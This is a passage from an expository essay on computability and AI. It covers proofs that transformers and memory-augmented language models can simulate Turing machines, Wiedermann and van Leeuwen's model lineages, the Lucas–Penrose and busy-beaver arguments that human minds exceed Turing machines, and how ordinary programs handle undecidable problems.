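They also show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. The main problem is the tape, since the machine can erase and overwrite its symbols but the transformer can only add to the end of its text. Their solution is to keep a log. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol that the machine writes and the direction in which the head moves. To find out which symbol is under the head now, it does the following:

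1. It adds up all the recorded moves, which gives the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

If the Turing machine's head has never visited a square, that square still has its original contents. Attention is well suited to looking up earlier visits because it is designed to find relevant earlier positions in a text. The simulation is also efficient, using one token for each step of the machine.

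What a transformer can compute therefore depends on how much it can write before it answers. Combining the results of Merrill and Sabharwal with those in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives the following picture for an input of length n, with numbers of about log n bits:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
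| About n | Every task for a finite-state machine, including the shell game, and some harder ones |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs make assumptions that real models don't satisfy. Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that transformers are Turing-complete, using only one layer to read the input and three to produce the output. But their construction needs unlimited output steps and numbers of unlimited precision, and they note that the result fails if the precision is fixed. It also needs "hard" attention, in which a position collects information only from the positions with the highest relevance score. Merrill and Sabharwal need only about log n bits of precision, but they still use a version of hard attention and slightly change how the network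 rescales its numbers between layers. Real models use "softmax" attention, which gives at least a little weight to every position that a token can see, and they usually round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer.

Newer work has closed most of this gap. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that a fixed transformer with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine. But as Brösamle and Eckstein note, the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps the machine takes, and the precision has to grow too. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to practice. It uses softmax attention and rounded numbers, and needs only about one token per step. But it doesn't provide a single network for all computations, because the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of a step limit that has to be set in advance.

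That growth is so slow that the limit hardly matters. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for their construction for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. A model that wrote a billion tokens per second would take more than 200 billion times the age of the universe to produce that much text.

They also analyse models that occasionally replace everything they have written with a summary and carry on from there. Such a model needs room only for the part of the tape that the Turing machine has used, not for the entire history of the computation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen left open whether a model that simulates a Turing machine has to contain every possible snapshot of the tape. It doesn't have to, because in the version with summaries the number of weights grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the tape length, so doubling the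 tape increases it very little.

### Adding a memory

In these constructions the model's own text serves as the tape, but a model can also use a separate memory. Schuurmans (2023) tried this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, using an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing any of its weights.

A small program around the model manages a memory with one entry for each square of the tape, one for the position of the head and one for the next prompt. In each cycle, the program fetches the prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the result to the model. The model replies with a few assignments, for example to write a 1, move right and load the prompt for another state, and the program carries them out. Schuurmans restricted the program to simple pattern matching, which a finite-state machine could do, so that the program couldn't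 do the computing itself.

The prompts describe a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. That makes 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 cases to check. The model got all 29 right. Because it always gives the same reply to the same prompt in this set-up, it will keep getting them right, and with unlimited memory the whole system could carry out any computation. Schuurmans found the model's behaviour "brittle", though. Some other models failed, and this one couldn't reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

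One objection is that the surrounding program still does part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) make this objection themselves in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, and remove the separate memory. They treat a long text as a queue. At each step, the model (Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001) looks at the two symbols at the front, the software adds the model's reply of one or two symbols to the back, and the front symbol drops out. Simulating the same 15-state machine this way takes 2,027 rules, and the model applied all of them correctly with a single fixed prompt. Ordinary chatbots don't process text as a queue of unlimited length, so this is still a modified system, though only slightly.

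The experiments show that a fixed model's finite number of states stops being a barrier to universality once the model has somewhere to write. They don't show that the models are intelligent, because much simpler systems are also universal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) remarks that universality isn't very difficult to achieve and that most general-purpose programming languages have it. A printed table with 30 entries, plus a tape and somebody to follow the table, is as universal as a model with 540 billion weights.

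An agent that can write and run code has an even simpler route, because the programming language is already universal. To play the shell game with a million swaps, it can write a loop of a few lines instead of following the ball itself.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The proofs about transformers establish that suitable weights exist, usually by describing them. But developers rely on training to find weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this makes their results asymmetric. If no weights allow a transformer to solve a problem, training can't help, but if some weights do, training may still fail to find them.

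Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search procedure, which tries digits and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Models that summarised their work at intervals reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole search in their context failed once the search got too long. Making these models larger helped, as the new theory suggests, while increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they cover only one task and small models. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that transformers are hard to train on some finite-state tasks, even though suitable weights exist.

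A model that has learned a procedure on short inputs may also fail to apply it correctly to longer ones. Jiang and colleagues address this by proving their theorem for a class of transformers that, in theory, can generalise from short inputs to long ones. They support the theorem by training transformers on tasks that involve complicated arithmetic. Van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that language models often have trouble keeping track of a changing situation, and that the Turing-completeness proofs suggest this is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. But they caution that something possible in theory may not be easy or efficient to achieve, and add that changes to the architecture might help.

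The theorems do not show what training will produce, so computability theory neither supports nor refutes the sceptical claim that training will fail. Testing that claim requires looking at how trained models perform.

### Can a succession of models do more?

The second half of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's paper poses the most serious challenge to premise 1. They consider an endless sequence of models, which they call a lineage. Each model replaces the one before it at some point, for instance because the developer has released an update or the input has outgrown the old model's memory.

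Wiedermann and van Leeuwen compare lineages with Turing machines that receive their input bit by bit while they run and also get "advice". Advice is extra information from outside that depends only on the length of the input so far, not on its content. Theorem 5 states that for every machine of this kind there is a lineage that does the same. Theorem 6 states the converse, that for every lineage there is such a machine. In the proof, the i-th piece of advice is a complete description of the i-th model, which the machine reads and uses to run the model. Theorem 7 combines the two results into an equivalence. Because Turing machines with advice can do things that ordinary ones cannot, they attribute super-Turing power to lineages. They also infer that the generation of knowledge is not, in general, an algorithmic process.

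The power comes from the advice. A machine could decide the halting problem if its advice gave the number of programs of each length that halt. Suppose that each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits encodes a program together with its input, and that the advice for length ten is 613, meaning that exactly 613 of these programs halt. The machine can run all 1,024 programs side by side until 613 of them have stopped, and the other 411 will run forever.

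The machine does only ordinary computation here, but it couldn't have produced the list of numbers, because a program that computed the right number for every length would make the halting problem decidable. The definition of advice allows the machine to be given the numbers without requiring that anybody could find them. In the same way, there is a lineage in which the tenth model contains the number 613 and every other model contains the correct number for its own length. Each of these models exists as a mathematical object, but a developer can't work out from this which one to build.

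Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say they mean only that Turing machines without advice cannot simulate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 5. The theorem covers machines with any advice, including the halting numbers, so some lineages in their model do decide the halting problem. More importantly, the theorems give no reason to think that any real lineage does. They would apply equally to an endless series of printed books in which volume n lists the correct halting answers for all programs of up to n symbols, and that would not show that publishers have super-Turing power.

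Developers have released a finite number of models, and one program could contain all of them and switch from each to the next. A lineage of models could go beyond Turing machines only if it continued forever in a way that no program could reproduce. Developers make new models by running training programs on data and by choosing designs that did well in tests. Chance plays a part, but random numbers don't enable a Turing machine to decide problems that it otherwise couldn't. Anything uncomputable would have to come from the data or the developers, and there is no evidence that it comes from either.

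If developers could pass uncomputable knowledge on to their models, premise 1 of the undecidability argument would be false of generative AI in the long run, so a defender of the argument shouldn't want this to be possible. Without such knowledge, premise 1 holds for lineages of models as well as for single models, and a model that writes out its steps and has enough memory can compute exactly what other software can.

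## Whether human reasoning goes beyond Turing machines

Generative models can compute exactly what Turing machines can, so the undecidability argument has to show that general intelligence needs more. One way would be to find something people do that no Turing machine can. General AI in the usual sense would then have to do it too.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that human mathematical reasoning goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a computer with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle.

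### Lucas and the Gödel sentence

Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem by constructing, for any suitable formal system F, a statement G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is routine. F would then prove both G(F) and its negation, which is a contradiction. So if F is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

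Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turns this into an argument about minds:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

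Turing's theorem would have been a more obvious starting point than Gödel's. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. He chose Gödel's because it also raises questions about truth. Turing's theorem shows only that every machine fails in some case, and Lucas wanted a case where the machine fails but a person succeeds.

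An engineer could respond by adding G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Even if the engineer built in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences for ever, the resulting system would still be incomplete. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name one particular machine, and he then finds something it cannot do.

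Alan Turing had already objected that nobody can beat all machines at once, since another machine may answer the question that the first could not. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must believe that some single machine matches it, so beating each candidate in turn is enough. This is a fair answer, but it works only if Lucas can beat every candidate, and to beat one he has to know that G(F) is true.

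### Knowing that a system is consistent

G(F) is true only if F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including G(F), which is then false. So what the proof gives Lucas is a conditional: if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if a sound formal system F, one that proves only truths, captured all of our reasoning. The comparison comes out like this:

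| Statement | Can F prove it? | Can a person establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| If F is consistent, then G(F) is true | Yes | Yes |
| F is consistent | No | For some systems |
| G(F) is true | No | For the same systems |

People have good reasons to believe that some systems are consistent. The usual axioms of arithmetic, for example, seem obviously true of the counting numbers. But Lucas needs to know that whichever system captures his own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and Chalmers notes that such a system might be as complex as the brain. Nobody can look at an arbitrary system of that size and tell whether it will ever produce a contradiction.

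Even if a system is consistent, adding the claim that it is consistent can produce a contradiction. Penrose wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* that the result is always consistent, but the logician Solomon Feferman gives a counterexample in his review of the book, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995). The counterexample adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The enlarged system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and therefore can't refute the new axiom. But if we add the claim that the enlarged system is consistent, it follows that Peano arithmetic, which is part of that system, is consistent too, and this contradicts the false axiom. Somebody who started from the enlarged system and reasoned as Lucas recommends would contradict themselves.

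The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion: if I am a Turing machine, I cannot both find out which one I am and prove that it is consistent. That would be a limit on self-knowledge, but it would not prevent anyone from building AI.

Lucas anticipated the problem. He concedes that nobody can give an absolute proof of consistency, but he thinks people can step outside a formal system and argue informally that they are consistent. He argues that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, and that "we can, in a sense, decide to be consistent" by resolving to remove any contradiction we find. But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which looked like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it. And if people can rely on informal arguments,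 a program should be allowed to as well. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent program from formally proving its own consistency, but doesn't prevent it from giving an informal argument that it is consistent.

*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply to Lucas, compared his argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Critics have also constructed a similar sentence for Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he asserts it, he contradicts himself, yet everyone else can see that it is true. Presumably this does not show that everyone else has a more powerful kind of mind than Lucas.

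### Mistakes and infallibility

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system can prove every statement, whereas people won't assert just anything. He regards human contradictions as occasional malfunctions, not part of the design.

A program with contradictory rules does not have to assert everything either, because it can include another rule that blocks the contradictions. Lucas considers a rule that rejects the longer of two conflicting proofs, but dismisses it as arbitrary and irrational. Mathematicians have behaved rather like this, though. For more than a century they used infinitely small quantities in calculus, treating them as zero in some steps and not in others, and mostly got the right answers. A model of human reasoning has to fit how people reason, even where their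 reasoning isn't ideal.

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved conjectures provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that such a machine still follows rules, so we can find a Gödel sentence for it. But Gödel's theorem, in its usual form, applies to systems whose theorems a program can list. A program can list everything Rogers's machine ever asserts, but the list will include mistakes. It may be impossible to list only the assertions the machine never withdraws, since nobody can be sure that it won't withdraw a given assertion later. Some versions of Gödel's theorem cover machines that withdraw assertions, but a person using one would again have to know that the surviving assertions are true.

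Turing had dealt with infallibility in a 1947 lecture on a computer he was designing. He imagined a critic who says that a machine for recognising provable formulas must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would keep looking for new methods and ought eventually to succeed. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, arguing that we forgive the blunders mathematicians make when they try new methods, so we should allow the machine an occasional wrong answer too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a fallible machine can be.

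The halting theorem doesn't rule out a fallible halting checker that is better than every human programmer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect doesn't share the limits of machines.

Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentators on his second book, accepts that mathematicians make errors but considers this irrelevant, because the errors are correctable and he is interested in what people can understand in principle. He allows that it might seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational and the ideal they strive for as non-computational, but asks how a computational being could get anywhere near such an ideal.

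A very simple program can get closer and closer to a complete solution of the halting problem, which no program can compute. It lists all programs and marks each one "runs for ever". It then runs them all side by side, a step at a time, and changes a program's mark to "halts" when that program stops. Every mark is eventually correct and stays correct. The program can never confirm that all the remaining "runs for ever" marks are right, but mathematicians can't confirm that all their beliefs are right either.

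### An algorithm that nobody can check

Penrose restated Lucas's argument in terms of Turing machines, which connects it directly to undecidability. Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A to establish that certain computations never stop. A takes two numbers, q and n. It may fail to stop in many cases, but if it stops, program number q runs for ever on input n.

1. When both of its inputs are the same number, A is a program with a single input. It must therefore appear somewhere in the list of all programs, say as number k.
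2. So when A runs on the pair (k, k), it does exactly what program k does on input k.
3. If A stopped on this pair, program k would run for ever on input k, because A is never wrong. But these are the same computation, so it would both stop and run for ever.
4. A therefore never stops on this pair. Program k runs for ever on input k, and A fails to establish this.

Anyone who knows that A is never wrong can follow these steps and learn something that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers agrees but sees no threat to AI in this conclusion, because the brain could be running a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

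Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that an algorithm for mathematics would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that people would recognise each of them as valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, neither of which consists of axioms and rules. One can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, so nobody could see that they are valid. The same is true of a transformer with hundreds of billions of weights.

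Scientists might one day discover by experiment which algorithm the brain runs, and then infer that it is sound because human reasoning is sound. Chalmers points out that this would not contradict Gödel's theorem. The theorem rules out proving the algorithm's consistency using only the algorithm's own resources, but it does not rule out learning about that consistency through observation.

Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced the required algorithm. It would have to go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our distant ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But general abilities often have uses that played no part in their evolution, such as playing chess or the piano. This explains how people can do advanced mathematics whether or not their general ability to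 understand is computational.

### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most reviewers overlooked. Chalmers regards it as much more challenging than the first, because it doesn't require anyone to examine an enormously complicated system and see that it is sound. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of mathematical proof that is available to me, or "I am F" for short.
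2. I trust my own methods of proof, so on this assumption F is sound. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, which on the same assumption is also sound.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing that F′ is supposed to be able to do.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

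Chalmers, drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, blames the contradiction on the assumption that we know our own reasoning is sound. He shows, without any mention of machines, that a thinker who is certain that their own beliefs are consistent can be led into a contradiction. A construction like Gödel's produces a statement S equivalent to "I do not believe S". The thinker can reason that believing S would make their beliefs contradictory. Since they are certain that their beliefs are consistent, they conclude that they do not believe S. But this is what S states, so they now believe S and have contradicted themselves. Chalmers concludes that our reasoning may be sound but that we cannot be unassailably certain of it.

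Penrose replies that his argument is only about claims that a particular computation never stops. S is not a claim of this kind, so the contradiction doesn't arise. He illustrates this with an imaginary oracle that asserts every true claim of this kind and no false ones. The oracle can, without contradiction, privately believe that its assertions are sound.

That seems to avoid Chalmers's contradiction, but the argument has another problem. A computer program, F, that assumes its own methods of proof are sound could go through all five of Penrose's steps and conclude "I am not F". That conclusion would be false, even if every claim F made about computations were correct. So a thinker who goes through these steps and finds them convincing could still be a program.

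Later versions of the argument also depend on an assumption about soundness. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, uses Turing machines directly instead of Gödel's theorem and concludes that some thought processes are not computable, but only if "a certain weak soundness hypothesis" holds.

People who doubt that the mind is a computer can also reject these arguments. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet he writes that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that conviction. His own reason is that mathematicians find proofs through hunches, insight and inspiration, not by mechanically going through all possible proofs. This describes mathematicians well, but programs don't have to work that way either. A language model, for example, suggests a proof without going through all the possible ones in order.

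Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or no human proof could ever settle whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. He called such problems absolutely unsolvable. His theorem doesn't determine which alternative is correct. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought even this conclusion was too hasty, because it isn't obvious what it means for a mind to be a Turing machine.

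### A person and a program face the same question

The possibility of unsolvable problems is easier to assess with some actual conjectures. In 1961, when Lucas published his paper, these three were all open:

- Fermat's last theorem: no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and the same holds for every higher power.
- A conjecture by Leonhard Euler, one case of which was that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power.
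- Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

For each of them, we can easily write a program that checks every possibility and stops if it finds a counterexample. Suppose we had asked a mathematician and a computer in 1961 whether each of these searches would ever stop.

The computer can use a fixed method, alternating between running the search and listing every proof from the standard axioms of set theory. If the search finds a counterexample, the computer answers "stops". If the computer finds a proof that none exists, it answers "runs for ever". The mathematician has the same two options, looking for a counterexample or a proof, but can be much more selective about where to look.

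In 1966, a computer search disproved Euler's conjecture by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, so a search for a counterexample to it never stops. The fixed method should eventually have reached both answers too, but listing proofs blindly until it reached one as long as Wiles's could have taken far longer than the age of the universe. The mathematicians' advantage here was efficiency, which doesn't affect what is computable.

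As far as anyone knew in 1961, Goldbach's conjecture could have been true but impossible to prove from the standard axioms. In that case the computer would never answer. The mathematician could look for a new axiom that settles the question, but would need some reason to believe the axiom is true, since an equally consistent one might settle the question the wrong way. Nobody has a method that finds a suitable axiom for every such question. If such a method consisted of exact rules, a program could follow it to decide the halting problem, which is impossible. If finding the axiom takes insight instead, the mathematician might never find it.

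*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* describes a method by which a person could supposedly determine whether a program halts. The person guesses how much memory the program needs, then runs it. A program that stays within a known amount of memory has finitely many configurations, so running it will eventually show whether it stops or repeats itself. The paper argues that the guess will be high enough with probability 1, because only finitely many numbers are too small and infinitely many are large enough. But this assumes that the person is equally likely to pick any whole number, and no such probability distribution exists. However the person guesses, some programs will need more memory than the person is likely to guess. A computer with a random number generator could also make the same guesses.

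### Bringsjord and the busy beaver

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord has given two other arguments that people are capable of super-Turing computation. One is in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (Bringsjord and Arkoudas, 2004). As a reviewer summarised it, no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, but we can imagine a person who performs infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it is logically possible for a person to solve it. We can learn little from this about actual people, who can't perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. We can also imagine a computer that does so, but that doesn't make actual computers any more powerful.

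The other argument uses the "busy beaver" function, Σ(n), which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. Among those that stop, Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any machine leaves on the tape. No program can compute Σ(n) for every n, because such a program would make the halting problem decidable.

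Bringsjord and several colleagues set out the argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2005) and describe it as "intended to be formidable, not conclusive". Its main premise is that if people can compute the busy beaver number Σ(n), they can eventually compute Σ(n + 1). People already know the first few values, so if the premise is true, they can eventually compute every value. No Turing machine can do that, so people would not be Turing machines.

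The weak point is the word "eventually". The known values don't support the premise, because a program can store any finite number of values in a table. There is also reason to doubt that people could keep finding values for ever. Aaronson reports in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that he and Adam Yedidia proved in 2016 that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle any value beyond the 7,910th. Stefan O'Rear later lowered this number to 748 or less. To get past that point, people would need new axioms and a way of telling which ones are true. Assuming that people will always find them means assuming that human insight has no limits, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

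In *Hypercomputing Minds*, Hertel (2020) offers progress on Σ(5) as numerical evidence for the premise. A five-state machine has about 63 trillion possible rule tables, and known methods had dealt with all but 1,676,482 of them. Hertel encoded the tape as a pair of whole numbers and looked for patterns in how they changed as a machine ran. Software then tried to prove by induction that each pattern would continue forever, which would mean that the machine never stops. This settled 1,468,620 of the remaining cases, or 88%.

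Hertel calls the result a bit more evidence for "Hypercomputing Minds". But it came from automated proofs on an ordinary computer, so if progress on Σ(5) were evidence of super-Turing powers, it would be evidence that the computer has them too.

Both Bringsjord and Hertel take inspiration from a remark by Gödel. Turing had assumed that a mind has only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel objected that although the number may be finite at each stage of a mind's development, it could grow without limit. That may be so, but the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape can also grow without limit. As with an endless succession of models, growth alone is not enough to go beyond Turing machines, and Gödel's remark gives no reason to think that a mind's growth is uncomputable.

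### What a proof would have to show

Rapaport (2022) defends the opposite view in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue the other side. He defines AI as the part of computer science that investigates how much of cognition is computable. Because computability is a mathematical question, he argues that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Experts generally accept the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but no argument against the computability of cognition has won similar acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical obstacle to AI.

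This claim is modest, and the long dispute over Lucas's argument supports it. Rapaport doesn't claim to have proved that cognition is computable, and he leaves physical obstacles aside. He is also right that observing people could not settle the question by itself, because any finite set of answers could also come from a program. A well-tested theory of the brain that involved uncomputable processes would be better evidence. Penrose hopes physics will provide one, but he bases his argument that the brain needs such processes largely on Gödel's theorem.

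Even if Lucas were right, AI might still match people at ordinary intellectual work. He accepts that engineers may be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, and denies only that a single machine could simulate all of it. He also grants that the question each machine fails on is "niggling". A system that could do scientific research, write software and learn any new job as well as people do, but could not establish its own Gödel sentence, would still be general AI in the sense that matters to the companies trying to build it.

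## How ordinary computers deal with undecidable problems

Nobody has shown that people can decide an undecidable problem. Premise 3 of the undecidability argument is therefore plausible only if "handling" such a problem means something weaker, like solving many of its instances. Ordinary computers can do that too. The halting theorem rules out a program that always stops, covers every instance, never errs and never changes its answer, but a program that lacks just one of these properties can still be very useful.

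### Searching for a yes

Running a program will confirm that it halts, if it does. A similar search works for every semi-decidable problem. In 1946 the logician Emil Post published an undecidable puzzle about pairs of strings, which Eberbach includes among his examples. Given a finite list of pairs, the puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in the top row as in the bottom row. Here is a list with three pairs:

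| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | bab | a | b |
| Bottom | b | ab | ba |

The sequence 2, 3, 1 works, because both rows then spell "abbab". A program can find it by trying all 3 sequences of one pair, then all 9 sequences of two, then all 27 sequences of three. This search will solve any puzzle that has a solution, but it never ends if there is none.

But many unsolvable puzzles are easy to recognise. If every top string is longer than the string below it, the top text will always be longer than the bottom text, so no sequence can work. A program that checks for this before searching settles infinitely many puzzles on which the plain search would run for ever. Programmers can keep adding such checks. Undecidability means only that no program will ever recognise all the unsolvable puzzles.

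One can also restrict an undecidable problem to a part that is decidable. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives the example of Turing machines with two states and two symbols, for which a program can decide halting. Similarly, designers of a programming language can ensure that every program stops by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Some computable functions cannot be programmed in such a language, but people need hardly any of them in practice.

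### Answering "don't know"

A termination prover is a program that tries to prove that other programs stop. Some can also prove that a program runs forever. A termination prover answers "stops" only if it finds a proof that the program stops. If it finds no proof either way, it answers "don't know".

A common way to prove that a program stops is to look for a whole number that gets smaller each time the program goes round a loop and can never fall below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers divides the first number by the second, then repeats this with the second number and the remainder. Starting from 1071 and 462, it goes to 462 and 147, then to 147 and 21, then to 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the second number falls in every round. A prover that establishes this has shown that the method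 stops for every pair of positive whole numbers, which testing could not do. The prover also avoids Saba's regress of test programs that might never finish, because it analyses the program's text instead of running it.

The same method fails on a short loop known as the Collatz problem. The loop halves a number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and stops on reaching 1. Starting from 7, the numbers go 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on, and reach 1 after 16 steps. They rise and fall, and no obvious quantity shrinks in every round, so a prover will normally return "don't know".

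A prover that always stops and is never wrong has to answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the missing answers would let it decide every case, which is impossible for an undecidable problem. But a programmer who gets a "don't know" can often rewrite the loop so that the prover can reach an answer.

### Settling almost all programs

A simple method settles almost every instance of the halting problem for one common type of Turing machine. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov consider machines whose tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. If the head moves off the left end, the computation breaks off, which they count as not halting. Their method runs a program with n states for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the program halts or falls off the tape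 before repeating a state, and no answer otherwise. As n grows, the share of n-state programs the method settles approaches 100%.

The proof concerns a randomly chosen program. If the program has a huge number of states, its first thousand steps will almost certainly all lead to states it has not been in before. Each new state brings a new rule, and half of all possible rules move the head left and half move it right, so the head moves as if by coin toss. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk returns to its starting point with probability 1, which implies that the head will eventually step off the left end.

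The method works because almost all programs of this type crash before they do anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov call it "unsatisfactory" that their proof fails for tapes that are endless in both directions. For those machines, they show only that a simple check settles the programs with no rule that leads to the halt state, which are about 13.5% of large programs. They also point out that if we counted every C++ file with a syntax error as a program that does nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial. A high percentage of all possible programs is therefore very weak evidence about the programs that people write.

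### Eberbach's percentages

This is also a problem for Eberbach's proposal to grade undecidable problems by the percentage of their instances that are undecidable. Every problem scores 0%, because no single instance is undecidable, but he expects decidable problems to score 0% and the hardest undecidable ones to score 100%.

Eberbach defines a class of problems for which no yes instance can be decided in finitely many steps. His main example is the set of programs that do not accept their own text as input. But a program whose only rule is to keep moving right never accepts anything, so anyone who reads the rule can see that the program is a yes instance.

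A sound version would be based on the share of instances that a single program can answer correctly if it may say "don't know" to the rest. *Universality and Almost Decidability* turns this into a definition. A set of whole numbers has density 1 if the share of numbers from 1 to N that belong to it approaches 100% as N grows. A problem is "almost decidable" if one program can decide it on a decidable set of instances with density 1. Because any possible program counts, this is a property of the problem rather than a score for one program. Some undecidable problems are almost decidable.

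Even so, the result depends on how we number the instances. Suppose we assign the halting questions to the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and make the answer for every other number "no". There are 999 squares below a million, so a program that answers "don't know" for the squares and "no" for everything else correctly answers 99.9% of the instances in that range, and the share keeps rising as the range grows. The new problem is as hard as the old one, because a program that decided all of it would also decide the halting problem. Hamkins and Miasnikov use a similar construction to show that equally hard problems can have completely different densities.

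Eberbach mentions using a probability distribution over the inputs, which is the useful part of his idea. One could sample the programs that companies release and measure how many a termination prover can settle, though the result would depend on the prover.

### Guessing and revising

A program can eventually answer every instance of the halting problem correctly if it is allowed to revise its answers. The program described in the reply to Penrose marks every program "runs for ever" until it detects that the program has stopped, so it changes each answer at most once.

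Logicians call this computation in the limit. The program keeps producing answers, and for each instance it eventually reaches the right answer and stops changing it. Some problems need more than one change. To find out whether a program prints exactly one 0, we can start with "no", switch to "yes" if it prints a 0, and switch back to "no" if it prints another.

By the limit lemma, ordinary computers can solve in this way exactly the problems that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could decide. The oracle machine stops when it has the answer, but the ordinary computer usually cannot determine whether its current answer is final. If it always could, the problem would be decidable. Some problems are too hard even for this method, such as determining whether a program halts on every possible input.

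Eberbach lists "inductive Turing machines", which compute in the limit, among his super-Turing models. The difference is mostly in the label. These machines are ordinary computers that keep running, and they count as super-Turing only because we treat their last answer as the output, even though we may not know which answer is the last. Scientists are in a similar position when they keep a theory until an observation contradicts it.

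### The fifth busy beaver number

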